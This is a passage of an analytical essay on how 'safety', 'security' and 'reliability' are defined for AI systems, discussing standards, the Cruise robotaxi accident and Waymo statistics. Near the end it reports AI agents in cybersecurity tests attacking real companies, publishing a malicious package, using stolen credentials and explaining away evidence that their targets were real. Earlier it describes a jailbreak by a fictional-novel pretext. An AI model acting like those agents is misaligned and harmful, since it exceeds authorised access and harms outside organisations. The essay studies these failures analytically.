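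*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) explains this growth with an idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed in 2016 that concepts of harm tend to expand in two directions. "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It expanded sideways to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and downwards to milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act not intended to hurt.

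Fearnley and Habli measure how far "safety" has moved from its meaning in safety engineering, which is essentially Guide 51's freedom from intolerable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Harm to health includes severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as well as broken bones. They start from this definition because industrial standards such as IEC 61508 use it, engineers broadly agree on it, and many AI researchers present their work as a continuation of safety engineering.

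A hiring program that rejects qualified applicants because of their race is an example of sideways expansion. Many writers on AI now call such a program unsafe, although it injures nobody physically and damages no property. Fearnley and Habli also count existential risk as a sideways expansion. Downward expansion has brought in milder effects on health, such as when social media algorithms encourage compulsive use and leave people feeling worse, without causing anything a doctor would call trauma.

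Fearnley and Habli's account works well for bias and wellbeing, but less well for extinction. The AI safety community began with extinction and took up bias later. Two groups had been using "safety" for different concerns, and their uses merged, so the word's meaning in AI did not gradually widen from injuries to extinction. Fearnley and Habli partly allow for this, since they compare AI safety with safety in general as well as tracing changes over time. It is also debatable whether extinction is a new kind of harm, since safety already covers deaths. They reply that people who worry about existential risk also fear losing human freedom and purpose, which no industrial standard covers.

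Some cases of bias may also fit the old definition if an analyst traces their consequences far enough. Khlaaf, who criticises AI researchers for misusing "safety", gives a biased language model as an example of a hazard. She rates its severity as critical because it could contribute to radicalisation or discrimination that leaves several people with physical or mental injuries. On her view, the engineer's concept can cover bias if someone states who could be hurt, how badly and how often.

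Fearnley and Habli expect two benefits from the expansion, though they do not say whether it is good or bad overall. People who assess an AI system's risks will look at its effects on users and society as well as its data and code. And because "safe" could now mean so many things, anyone who writes a safety case will have to specify which harms it covers, for whom, and why these matter more than others. Habli and McDermid (2024) had already asked whether safety engineers could realistically take on AI's less tangible harms.

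The problems that Fearnley and Habli describe are already visible. Researchers who study bias and those who study extinction risk argue about who belongs in the field, and some reject the "AI safety" community altogether. After the 2023 summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the American agency that protects workers from injury to also prevent discrimination and retrain people who have lost their jobs. Fearnley and Habli add that if "safe" means "good in every way", it is harder to see when making a system safer would make it worse in other ways.

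The benefits are less certain than the drawbacks. A broad definition does not force anyone to be specific, and a developer can use it to publish a "safety case" that is vague about which harms it covers. Fearnley and Habli do not count how often writers have become more precise.

### One conversation, four answers

Researchers have proposed several ways to clear up the confusion between the three words, and one example shows how the proposals differ. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products, and it refuses. He then says he needs the information for a novel, and the chatbot gives him the recipe.

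#### Dividing by intent

Lin and colleagues classify problems by whether anyone intends harm. They define AI safety as an AI system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings. AI security is its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data has a safety problem, while one that someone tricks into bypassing its filters to produce malicious code has a security problem.

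They justify the division by pointing out that each side needs different tools. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To catch accidental changes, she adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. If noise changes the message, the number no longer matches, and Bob knows that something went wrong. But however carefully Alice calculates the checksum, an eavesdropper called Eve can deliberately change the message and calculate a new checksum. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob know.

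The poison recipe counts as a security failure if the user only pretended to be writing a novel because he wants to hurt a neighbour. If he really is a novelist, no one has attacked the chatbot, and the same recipe is a safety failure, or perhaps no failure at all. The developer cannot tell which from the text of the conversation, which is all they see. Qi and colleagues call this a grey area and note that many people send chatbots provocative messages out of curiosity or for fun.

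Intent is therefore more useful for choosing defences in advance than for labelling incidents afterwards. Lin and colleagues also leave reliability inside safety, since they want AI safety to ensure "ethical, reliable operation". Ladkin's question would still apply. But Lin and colleagues' definitions have caught on to some extent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, adopts them, though it groups its chapters by shared defences, pairing safety with robustness and security with privacy.

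#### Two perspectives on every risk

Qi and colleagues argue that people managing the risks of an AI system should examine each risk from both a safety and a security perspective, whatever definitions they use. Like Boehm, they distinguish safety from security by whether the system causes the harm or suffers it, but for security they consider only harm from attackers.

They apply this to a dispute much like the case of the poison recipe. Researchers often show that they can "jailbreak" a chatbot, or get round its refusals, by making it explain how to build a bomb. Critics answer that the explanations are too naive to work, so nobody is in danger. The critics have a point about safety, but from the security perspective the refusal was a protective barrier and someone broke it, which matters even if nothing very dangerous was behind it. A more capable model with the same weak barrier might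 give instructions that work.

The two perspectives also call for different calculations. Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable numbers inside the chatbot, $x$ for a request, and $L(\theta, x)$ for how bad the chatbot's answer is. Developers who want fewer accidents choose $\theta$ to make the average answer to ordinary requests, drawn from a distribution $D$, as harmless as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(\theta, x)]$$

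To stop attackers, they have to make the worst answer as harmless as possible, over the whole set $A$ of requests that an attacker could write:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x \in A} \, L(\theta, x)$$

If one ordinary request in a million gets the recipe, the average result is excellent, but an attacker who discovers the wording can use it every time. Random faults in a pair of controllers differ in the same way from an exploit that disables both. This difference also explains why the two groups of researchers can disagree about a filter that blocks most harmful requests. The filter may prevent much accidental harm, and Qi and colleagues think it is wrong to call it useless just because a determined attacker can defeat it.

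Legal responsibility may also depend on the difference. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US court could hold a company liable if it released a chatbot with no safeguards and someone came to harm. If the company had followed best practice and the user deliberately got round the safeguards, the court might decide that the user had broken the chain of causation. Both the law and the definition of best practice are unsettled.

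Qi and colleagues fear that using a single word will lead people to overlook one of the perspectives. If researchers call for "AI safety" rules and mean to include attacks, officials used to separating safety from security may write rules that cover only accidents. They give the example of medical devices. American manufacturers already had to manage the risks of their products, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and a 2022 law made this compulsory. Qi and colleagues also counted 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security" in Meta's report on its Llama 2 model. This is weaker evidence. It shows which word Meta preferred, but a team could test a model against attackers and call the work safety.

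#### Safety as all prevention of harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define AI safety as a field rather than a property of a machine. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI systems. They reject two narrower views, which restrict the field to catastrophes or to the methods of safety engineering.

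Their first argument is that only the broad aim of preventing harm holds the field together. Philosophers who study whether intelligent machines would seek power share no method with programmers who detect unusual inputs. Small and large harms may also have the same source. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because both were in the text it learned from.

Their second argument compares the results of three imagined research communities. One ranks projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent, another considers only projects that address catastrophes, and a third considers only engineering projects. They conclude that the first would prevent the most harm, since the others dismiss some good projects without comparing their merits. Preventing extinction could still come first, but people who favor it would have to show that working on it prevents more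 harm than the alternatives.

For Harding and Kirk-Giannini, anyone who tries to stop a chatbot from handing out a poison recipe is doing AI safety research, whether the user is planning a murder or writing a novel. This definition avoids having to guess the user's intentions, but it doesn't help the developer choose a defence, because one that stops a careless user may not stop a persistent one. The second argument also assumes that a large, mixed community can judge how much harm each project will prevent. A broad label does not give its members the expertise to compare a study of hiring software with a study of superintelligence. If they lack that expertise, they may do better in separate groups with experts who understand the work, and those groups could still share the label.

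#### Words taken over and emptied

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which is mainly about military uses of AI, Khlaaf and Myers West accuse developers and "AI safety" organisations not only of confusing the terms but of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the trusted words of safety engineering while changing their meanings.

Khlaaf and Myers West start by asking who decides how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit close to the risks of everyday life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West find no such figure behind AI developers' promises that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe". They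 argue that the developers have decided for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

Khlaaf and Myers West then trace how three terms changed meaning. "Safety" used to mean preventing intolerable harm in a particular setting, and developers now use it for alignment, or for keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. A "safety case" used to show that a system met a target already set by a risk analysis. For the overheating reactor, that target was one accident in 50,000 years. In their reading, Google DeepMind's safety framework reversed the order by deriving a target from the safety case. "Red teaming" used to mean staging attacks, and developers now use it for probing models. Khlaaf and Myers West think the closest engineering equivalent to this probing is stress testing, which looks for failures at the edge of what a system can handle.

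In the poison recipe example, a red team might find the novelist's trick before release. The developer would then train the model to resist it and report that the chatbot had passed further red teaming. By the standards of Khlaaf and Myers West, this would not show that the chatbot was safe. Someone would first have to specify who will use it and for what, how often it may give out such a recipe, and who agreed to that limit. The answers might be very different for a chatbot used by trained chemists and one used by schoolchildren.

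They warn that officials may hear familiar terms and assume that the usual guarantees apply. A military buyer who knows what a safety case for an aircraft contains might approve an AI system on the strength of a document with the same title. Their comparison of definitions shows that this could happen, but they do not document a case in which it did. They also acknowledge that developers may have weakened the old principles unintentionally.

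### Can new systems use old words?

Developers can reasonably reply that a general-purpose chatbot has no single job, no fixed setting and no record from which to calculate a failure rate, so methods designed for valves and relays may not work on it. They have also published arguments for others to criticise. Anthropic released sketches of what a safety case for more dangerous models might contain, and several companies publish "system cards", which describe a model's risks, how it was tested and the measures taken to control it.

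In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) support part of this reply. They expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to struggle with such unpredictable systems, and doubt that anyone could mathematically verify a large general-purpose model, because this is already hard for modest programs. They also find real safety reasoning in developers' work. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method cut the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A safety engineer would call this risk reduction and then ask whether anyone had agreed to accept the remaining risk.

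But Feakins and colleagues agree with Khlaaf and Myers West that AI safety cases differ greatly from the originals. An engineer begins a safety case when design begins and updates it until the system goes out of use. The AI versions are mostly arguments, made once a model is finished, that tests have found nothing that makes it too dangerous to release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not merely because they passed their tests. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results are enough. Feakins and colleagues also note that AI researchers use "threat model" for roughly what ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls a hazardous event, so the term no longer implies an attacker.

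The developers' reply is therefore a better argument for new methods than for keeping the old names. If nobody can yet estimate how often a chatbot will give dangerous advice, an honest report of what testers tried and found is valuable. But calling that report a safety case suggests that someone has set a limit and shown that the system stays within it. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, goes further and argues that developers' safety frameworks actually deliver security.

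### Official definitions

Governments have not settled on one vocabulary either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. As Qi and colleagues explain, the framework lists safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It refers readers to fields such as transport and healthcare for safety, and to NIST's own cybersecurity framework for security. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, covers the most capable models in a single chapter called "Safety and Security" but sets out separate safety and security measures. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in full in January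 2025, reviews the evidence for policymakers. Lin and colleagues note that it defines safety to include stopping people from using AI "for nefarious purposes", and limits security to resisting technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks. The second edition, from February 2026, still groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole.

| Document | Safety | Security | Reliability |
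|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Not endangering life, health, property or the environment | Withstanding attacks and protecting data and systems | A separate characteristic, needed for the others |
| EU code of practice | Keeping a model's large-scale risks acceptable, even when users try to get round its safeguards | Protecting the model from theft and unauthorised access | No separate heading |
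| International AI Safety Report | Preventing harm from malicious use, malfunctions and wider social effects | Resisting cyberattacks and leaks | One kind of malfunction |

Of the three, NIST's definitions are the closest to those of engineering, and the only ones that treat reliability as a separate property. The International AI Safety Report is the closest to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, because it uses "safety" for nearly everything that could go wrong.

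Whether the user who talked his way to a poison recipe presents a safety or a security problem depends on the document. NIST's framework would treat a deliberate attempt to defeat the chatbot's safeguards mainly as a security matter, as Lin and colleagues do. Under the EU code, resistance to jailbreaking is a safety measure, and the security measures would apply only if he tried to steal the model. Unless he really was writing a novel, the International AI Safety Report would class his conversation as malicious use, and therefore as a safety matter. A company that operates in both America and Europe could give the same jailbreak test to its security team for one report and to its safety team for another.

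"AI security" has also acquired a second meaning. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that the term can refer to protecting AI systems from cyberattacks or to the effects of advanced AI on national security. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, the new name could have either meaning.

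## Hazards that remain when an AI system is reliable and secure

People who call an AI system safe because it rarely breaks down and resists attackers can overlook dangers that involve neither a breakdown nor an attack. The silo elevator and the English reactor posed such dangers, as did a robotaxi that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street on 2 October 2023.

### The Cruise accident

The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. Cruise (2024) later released a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. At 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the robotaxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked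 her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

The robotaxi began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. It ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, but it found errors in how the software interpreted the scene. The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan showed that they might collide, but the software checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way. After the Nissan struck her, the software tracked her only intermittently. Just before the robotaxi hit her, only her raised leg was in view of the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. The software placed her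 beside the robotaxi instead of in front of it, and registered a side impact.

The pullover was a design feature. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car would either stay put or pull out of traffic after a collision, depending on what it had hit, where, and how hard. A frontal impact with a pedestrian would have triggered an emergency stop, but the side impact triggered the pullover. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre should have ended, but its map marked the edge of the lane wrongly, so it drove on, with the woman's legs visible to a side camera throughout. It stopped when her body made a wheel slip and the software detected that the car was not moving properly. Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

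Whether a component failed depends on its specification. If the collision detection software was supposed to identify where an impact came from, it failed, and the recall report lists a defect in all 950 copies. The Cruise accident is therefore a less clear example of a hazard without component failure than the English reactor, where every part worked as specified. But the defect was in the software's design, so better parts or maintenance would not have removed it.

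Besides better perception, another possible remedy was a rule to wait. Koopman, a safety engineer, thinks a car that has probably hit someone should at least wait for a remote operator's permission before moving. Cruise's operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. A rule to wait would protect people even when the software misjudges a collision. However, a stationary car can block an ambulance, and Cruise had already clashed with the city over cars that got in the way of emergency crews.

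The two analyses disagree about the first impact. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the woman only by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that the car had reason to be going more slowly. It had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, which he considers inconsistent with California's rules on pedestrians in crosswalks. Smith (2024), commenting on the law firm's report, notes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. There is little to dispute about the dragging, since Exponent itself concluded that an attentive human would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

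### A standard for hazards without malfunction

The car industry already had a standard for such hazards, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). ISO 26262 covers only hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448 deals with "functional insufficiencies", which can make a car dangerous even when nothing malfunctions. An insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, where nobody stated the right behaviour, or a limit of performance, where a working part is not good enough for the job. It may do no harm until a triggering condition occurs. In the Cruise accident, that condition was a person lying close in front of the bumper.

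*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a 2025 paper, describes how engineers identify hazards and check whether they could hurt anyone and whether people could control them. The engineers then search for insufficiencies and the conditions that would trigger them. If the risk is too high, they improve the system or restrict its use. Finally, they plan tests to show that the remaining risk meets a limit they set beforehand.

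*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of an automated car passing a row of parked vehicles. A pedestrian may be standing behind one of them, and the car cannot predict what someone hidden from its sensors will do. The specification has a gap because the car's model of its surroundings does not include hidden areas, and the triggering condition is a person in one of those areas. The engineers can add hidden areas to the specification, define how the car should behave near them, and require training data in which people have labelled them. An analysis of malfunctions would not lead to these changes, because a camera is not malfunctioning when it cannot see through a parked vehicle.

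The boundary between the two standards is not always clear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places a light detector's loss of sensitivity mainly under ISO 26262 and misleading radar reflections mainly under ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets in moisture involves both. Engineers who know about the boundary can at least check that someone is responsible for faults like this.

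ISO published the standard in June 2022, more than a year before the Cruise accident, so having separate terms for malfunctions and insufficiencies was not enough to prevent it. Analysts also have to imagine the triggering condition. Koopman reports that Cruise staff described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an accident as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

### What Waymo's crash rate shows

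Counting injuries avoids the need to imagine every hazard in advance. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

A low injury rate is better evidence of safety than a low rate of breakdowns because it counts injuries whatever the cause, including those a Waymo car causes while working exactly as designed. It is also a reason to allow the cars on the road before engineers have found every hazard, because human drivers would make many of the same trips and injure more people.

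But an average can miss rare hazards. If a hazard causes an accident once in $m$ million miles on average, the chance that a fleet drives $d$ million miles without one is

$$e^{-d/m}$$

Cruise estimated that with the old software, its cars might have had another collision as dangerous as this one once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Insurance Journal (2023). At the time of the accident, its cars had driven just over five million miles without injuring a pedestrian.

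| Average distance between accidents | Chance of none in 5 million miles | Chance of none in 270 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles | 61% | Almost zero |
| 100 million miles | 95% | 7% |
| 1 billion miles | 99.5% | 76% |

Even at the higher of Cruise's two rates, its fleet would more likely than not have driven five million miles without such an accident. Waymo's much longer record would probably include an accident caused by a hazard of that kind, but could easily include none from a hazard that causes one accident every billion miles.

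The calculation assumes that the cars keep driving in the same conditions with the same software. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, so these incidents don't add to its injury count. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reported that one of the recalls had no fix yet.

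The restrictions are consistent with the crash rate, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on most streets and still be dangerous at a freeway closure. California limited that danger while keeping the safety benefit on most streets.

An average can also hide how severe the failures are. *When and How Severely* (2026), a study of AI driving models, found that two kinds of sensor noise could push a car off its planned path by the same average distance, though one may cause mostly mild errors and the other a larger share of severe ones. A single noise limit for all six driving scenarios was also stricter than necessary in four of them, so setting a limit for each scenario can allow more driving in some and less in others.

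### The same model in another setting

The "AUC" in the title of *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) stands for "area under the curve", a common score for how well a model distinguishes one kind of case from another. The paper argues that a good score describes the model, while safety depends on how the model, the people around it and the organisation work together. On this view, developers who treat benchmarks for bias or alignment as measures of safety mistake a property of one component for a property of the whole system.

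One example is a program that American healthcare providers used to choose which patients should get extra care. Its developers had it predict each patient's healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Spending was typically lower for Black patients than for white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Predicting costs perfectly or protecting the program better against hackers would not have fixed this.

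The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a component's good record in one setting can mislead in another. Boeing had already used a version of one of the airliner's subsystems in a military tanker, and argued to regulators that its performance there was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not communicate to pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for more than a year.

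A model can also become less accurate when it is used at a new site. *Tutorial* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019) describes a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays well at the hospital where it was trained, but significantly worse at two other hospital networks. This is a reliability problem as well as a safety problem, so a reliability engineer who tested the model at each hospital would find it.

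*Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning* defines reliability but not safety. It uses "safety" mainly to mean resistance to inputs that someone has subtly altered, which is closer to security. Its advice is broader than that usage suggests. The first item on its checklist is whether the available data can answer the question at all, and a careful developer who asked whether data on healthcare costs could answer a question about illness might have noticed the problem.

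Because Kroll and colleagues choose their examples from known disasters, they can show that working components sometimes combine dangerously, but they can't show what share of AI's harms arise this way. They also reject treating AI as a source of disaster in itself. Their rejection became harder to defend in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests.

### What hazard analysts look for

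Hazard analysis lets developers look for causes of harm beyond the model before anyone gets hurt. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA, a hazard analysis method, to machines with a machine-learning component, most often self-driving vehicles. Nearly all analysed only the finished machine in operation. Only two also covered how developers had built it, although the training data may cause a wrong output. None covered the layers inside the model.

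Some of the same researchers had earlier adapted HAZOP, a method that chemical engineers have used since the 1970s. A team goes through a system part by part with a list of guide words, such as "no", "less" and "early", and asks what would happen if the part deviated from its purpose in that way. In a chemical plant, "less" might mean too little water. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) uses it to mean too little data for a machine-learning model.

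They tried the method on an underwater robot that finds its dock with a camera and an object-recognition model. Suppose that developers had tested only the model, by showing it pictures and counting its mistakes. Several of the problems that the team identified could escape such a test:

| What the team identified | Why the test could miss it |
|---|---|
| The camera's signal drops out, the robot takes no action, and the current carries it into an unsafe area | The test supplies every picture |
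| People label the training pictures wrongly | The test pictures may have the same wrong labels |
| An attacker plants misleading training data | The model may still do well on ordinary pictures |

To address the lost signal, the team suggested adding a backup acoustic guidance system, monitoring the camera, and keeping the robot at a safe distance whenever its position is uncertain. These measures would help even if the model recognised every picture correctly. The analysis identifies what could go wrong but not how often, so developers still need testing to decide which problems matter most.

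### Do safety frameworks deliver security?

Singhal describes a similar gap, arguing that developers' safety frameworks actually provide security. In these frameworks, AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commit to safeguards for any model that crosses one. California now requires large developers to publish these frameworks.

Singhal uses a definition from computer security, in which a policy divides a system's states into authorised and unauthorised, and security means keeping the system out of the unauthorised states. He contrasts safety and security in three ways. Safety depends on how much risk society will tolerate, while security depends on a policy that the system's owner writes. Safety concerns the whole system, including its users, but security often guards a boundary around one component. Safety engineers can stop, at least for a while, once the remaining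 risk is tolerable, whereas security engineers face attackers who keep adapting.

On all three counts, Singhal places the frameworks closer to security. A model that switches off its monitoring has broken a limit set by its developer, and the safeguards count as successful if the model stays within that limit. Even then, the people who deploy and use the model may combine it with other tools in dangerous ways. He compares this to a gun in a locked safe. The gun is secure, but whether anyone gets shot also depends on the law and on the training and habits of the people who can open the safe.

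Parts of the frameworks do assess harm, covering misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity because of the damage it could do. Meta commits to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". If a model has some capacity for independent action and deception, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that it will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. Singhal replies that developers still mainly measure what a model can do and how well they have contained it, and that they decide for themselves which risks are acceptable.

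His reply is a good criticism of who makes the decision, and Khlaaf and Myers West make much the same criticism. But it doesn't make the decision a matter of security. Managers of American military programmes have formally accepted remaining risks since the 1970s, and engineers call that system safety. A company that sets its own limit on deaths may set it badly, but it is still making a judgement about harm. Singhal's definition of security is also broad enough to cover almost any rule that someone enforces, even when there is no attacker.

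Singhal's point about scope is stronger. Suppose a hospital's AI agent sets infusion rates using a formula meant for adults, and the patient is a child. The agent could give an overdose even if it has no dangerous knowledge of biology, never resists its operators and stays within every threshold in its developer's framework. The frameworks are not designed to catch this, which is reasonable as long as the hospital does its own hazard analysis. But its managers may skip that analysis because the model complies with a "safety framework". Singhal warns of such false assurance but gives no example of a buyer who was misled. He also leaves open how effective the frameworks are, and acknowledges that practice is broadening, citing OpenAI's November 2026 description of safeguards from training to deployment.

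### When reliability can stand for safety

Some reliability engineers use "safety" and "reliability" interchangeably. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) explains in a footnote that it does so only for the probabilities of failures that affect safety. Within that limit, the choice of word makes no difference, because the statistics are the same whether a failure is dangerous or merely inconvenient.

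Their method starts with the whole machine. They use HAZOP to find the hazards, then fault trees to work out how each part could contribute to them. They set a safety target for the machine, such as being at least as safe as a human operator or a system without AI, and derive from it how often the machine-learning component may be wrong. They estimate the component's actual error rate only after this.

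That estimate also takes account of the setting. In simplified form, they divide the possible inputs into groups. If $p_i$ is the probability that an input in actual use belongs to group $i$, and $u_i$ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that group, then the overall probability of a misclassification is

$$\sum_i p_i\, u_i$$

Suppose an underwater robot misclassifies one picture in 1,000 in clear water and one in 50 in murky water. If 90% of its pictures come from clear water, it is wrong about 0.3% of the time:

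$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.0029$$

At a site where only 40% of the pictures come from clear water, the same model is wrong about 1.2% of the time:

$$0.4 \times 0.001 + 0.6 \times 0.02 = 0.0124$$

Using one word for safety and reliability does no harm when engineers identify the possible harms first and then choose which failures to count. The problem arises when people start with a convenient measure, such as a benchmark score or a count of breakdowns, and assume that anything it leaves out is not dangerous. A robot that is wrong 0.3% of the time may still drift into a wall when its camera signal drops out, so engineers need to list that hazard separately.

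The Cruise accident and the healthcare program show that such omissions can hurt people, but they do not show that confused terminology caused the omissions. Cruise's industry had separate standards for malfunctions and insufficiencies, and the developers of the healthcare program were explicitly concerned about bias. Clear terms can prompt people to look for a hazard, but do not guarantee that they will find it.

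Dong and colleagues' reasoning also does not extend to security. They measure the proportion of inputs the model gets wrong, and argue that proving there are none is neither necessary nor realistic. That makes sense when inputs arrive by chance, but not when an attacker chooses them.

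## When the AI system itself acts like an attacker

Lin and colleagues, like many engineers, separate safety from security by whether a person meant harm. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several outside organisations during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Nobody had told them to attack these organisations, so by this rule the break-ins were accidents. But the agents searched for weaknesses, tried another route when one failed, and in one case got around the controls meant to contain them. An engineer who treated the break-ins as random failures would wrongly assume that safeguards fail independently, as does one who multiplies the failure rates of two controllers that a single exploit can disable.

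### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it disclosed a fourth, from January, and published a much longer analysis.

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the filters that normally block hacking.

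In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 was given a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four runs it attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the reasoning it wrote as it worked, the model acknowledged that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

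An unreleased research model lost its practice target when the machine shut down on schedule. It searched the internet for the target and broke into another company's systems, but stopped after recognising the company's name. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew this assessment and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

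Experiments had changed the company's mind. Its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of each step in the PyPI run, one at a time, and asked whether they came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results real. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled only about 1% as real. The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then noted in 88% of replays that its target might be real, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, the same as before. Telling the model outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by that route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

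Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, by reading evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been lucky. When the researchers replayed up to ten actions from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it would have stopped within $n$ stretches would be

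$$1 - 0.945^n$$

This is about 49% after 120 actions and 94% after 500. But a model that has explained away one warning may explain away the next in the same way. The chances would then not be independent, and the model could go on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

### Three readings of the same case

Engineers could file these incidents under any of the three words:

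| Reading | What it looks for | What remedy it suggests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability failure | A part that did not meet its specification, here a test environment that should have had no internet access | Check every route to the internet before a run | Why a model with an open connection used it to attack strangers |
| Security breach | Access that the owners of the outside systems had not authorised | Limit what the model can reach, watch its traffic and cut it off | Why the model persisted, and what it will do in a job that requires access |
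| Safety or alignment failure | A model that discounted evidence that its surroundings were real and carried on | Train models to stop when a task is impossible or out of bounds, and test whether they do | The open connection, and the weak protection of the systems it led to |

OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, takes the reliability view, attributing the unauthorised access to a malfunction caused by misconfiguration. That is correct for the environment, but it is harder to say that the models malfunctioned, because their task was to find the hidden data and nobody had specified where they must not look. Similarly, nobody had specified that the silo elevator must be able to lower a fuelled missile.

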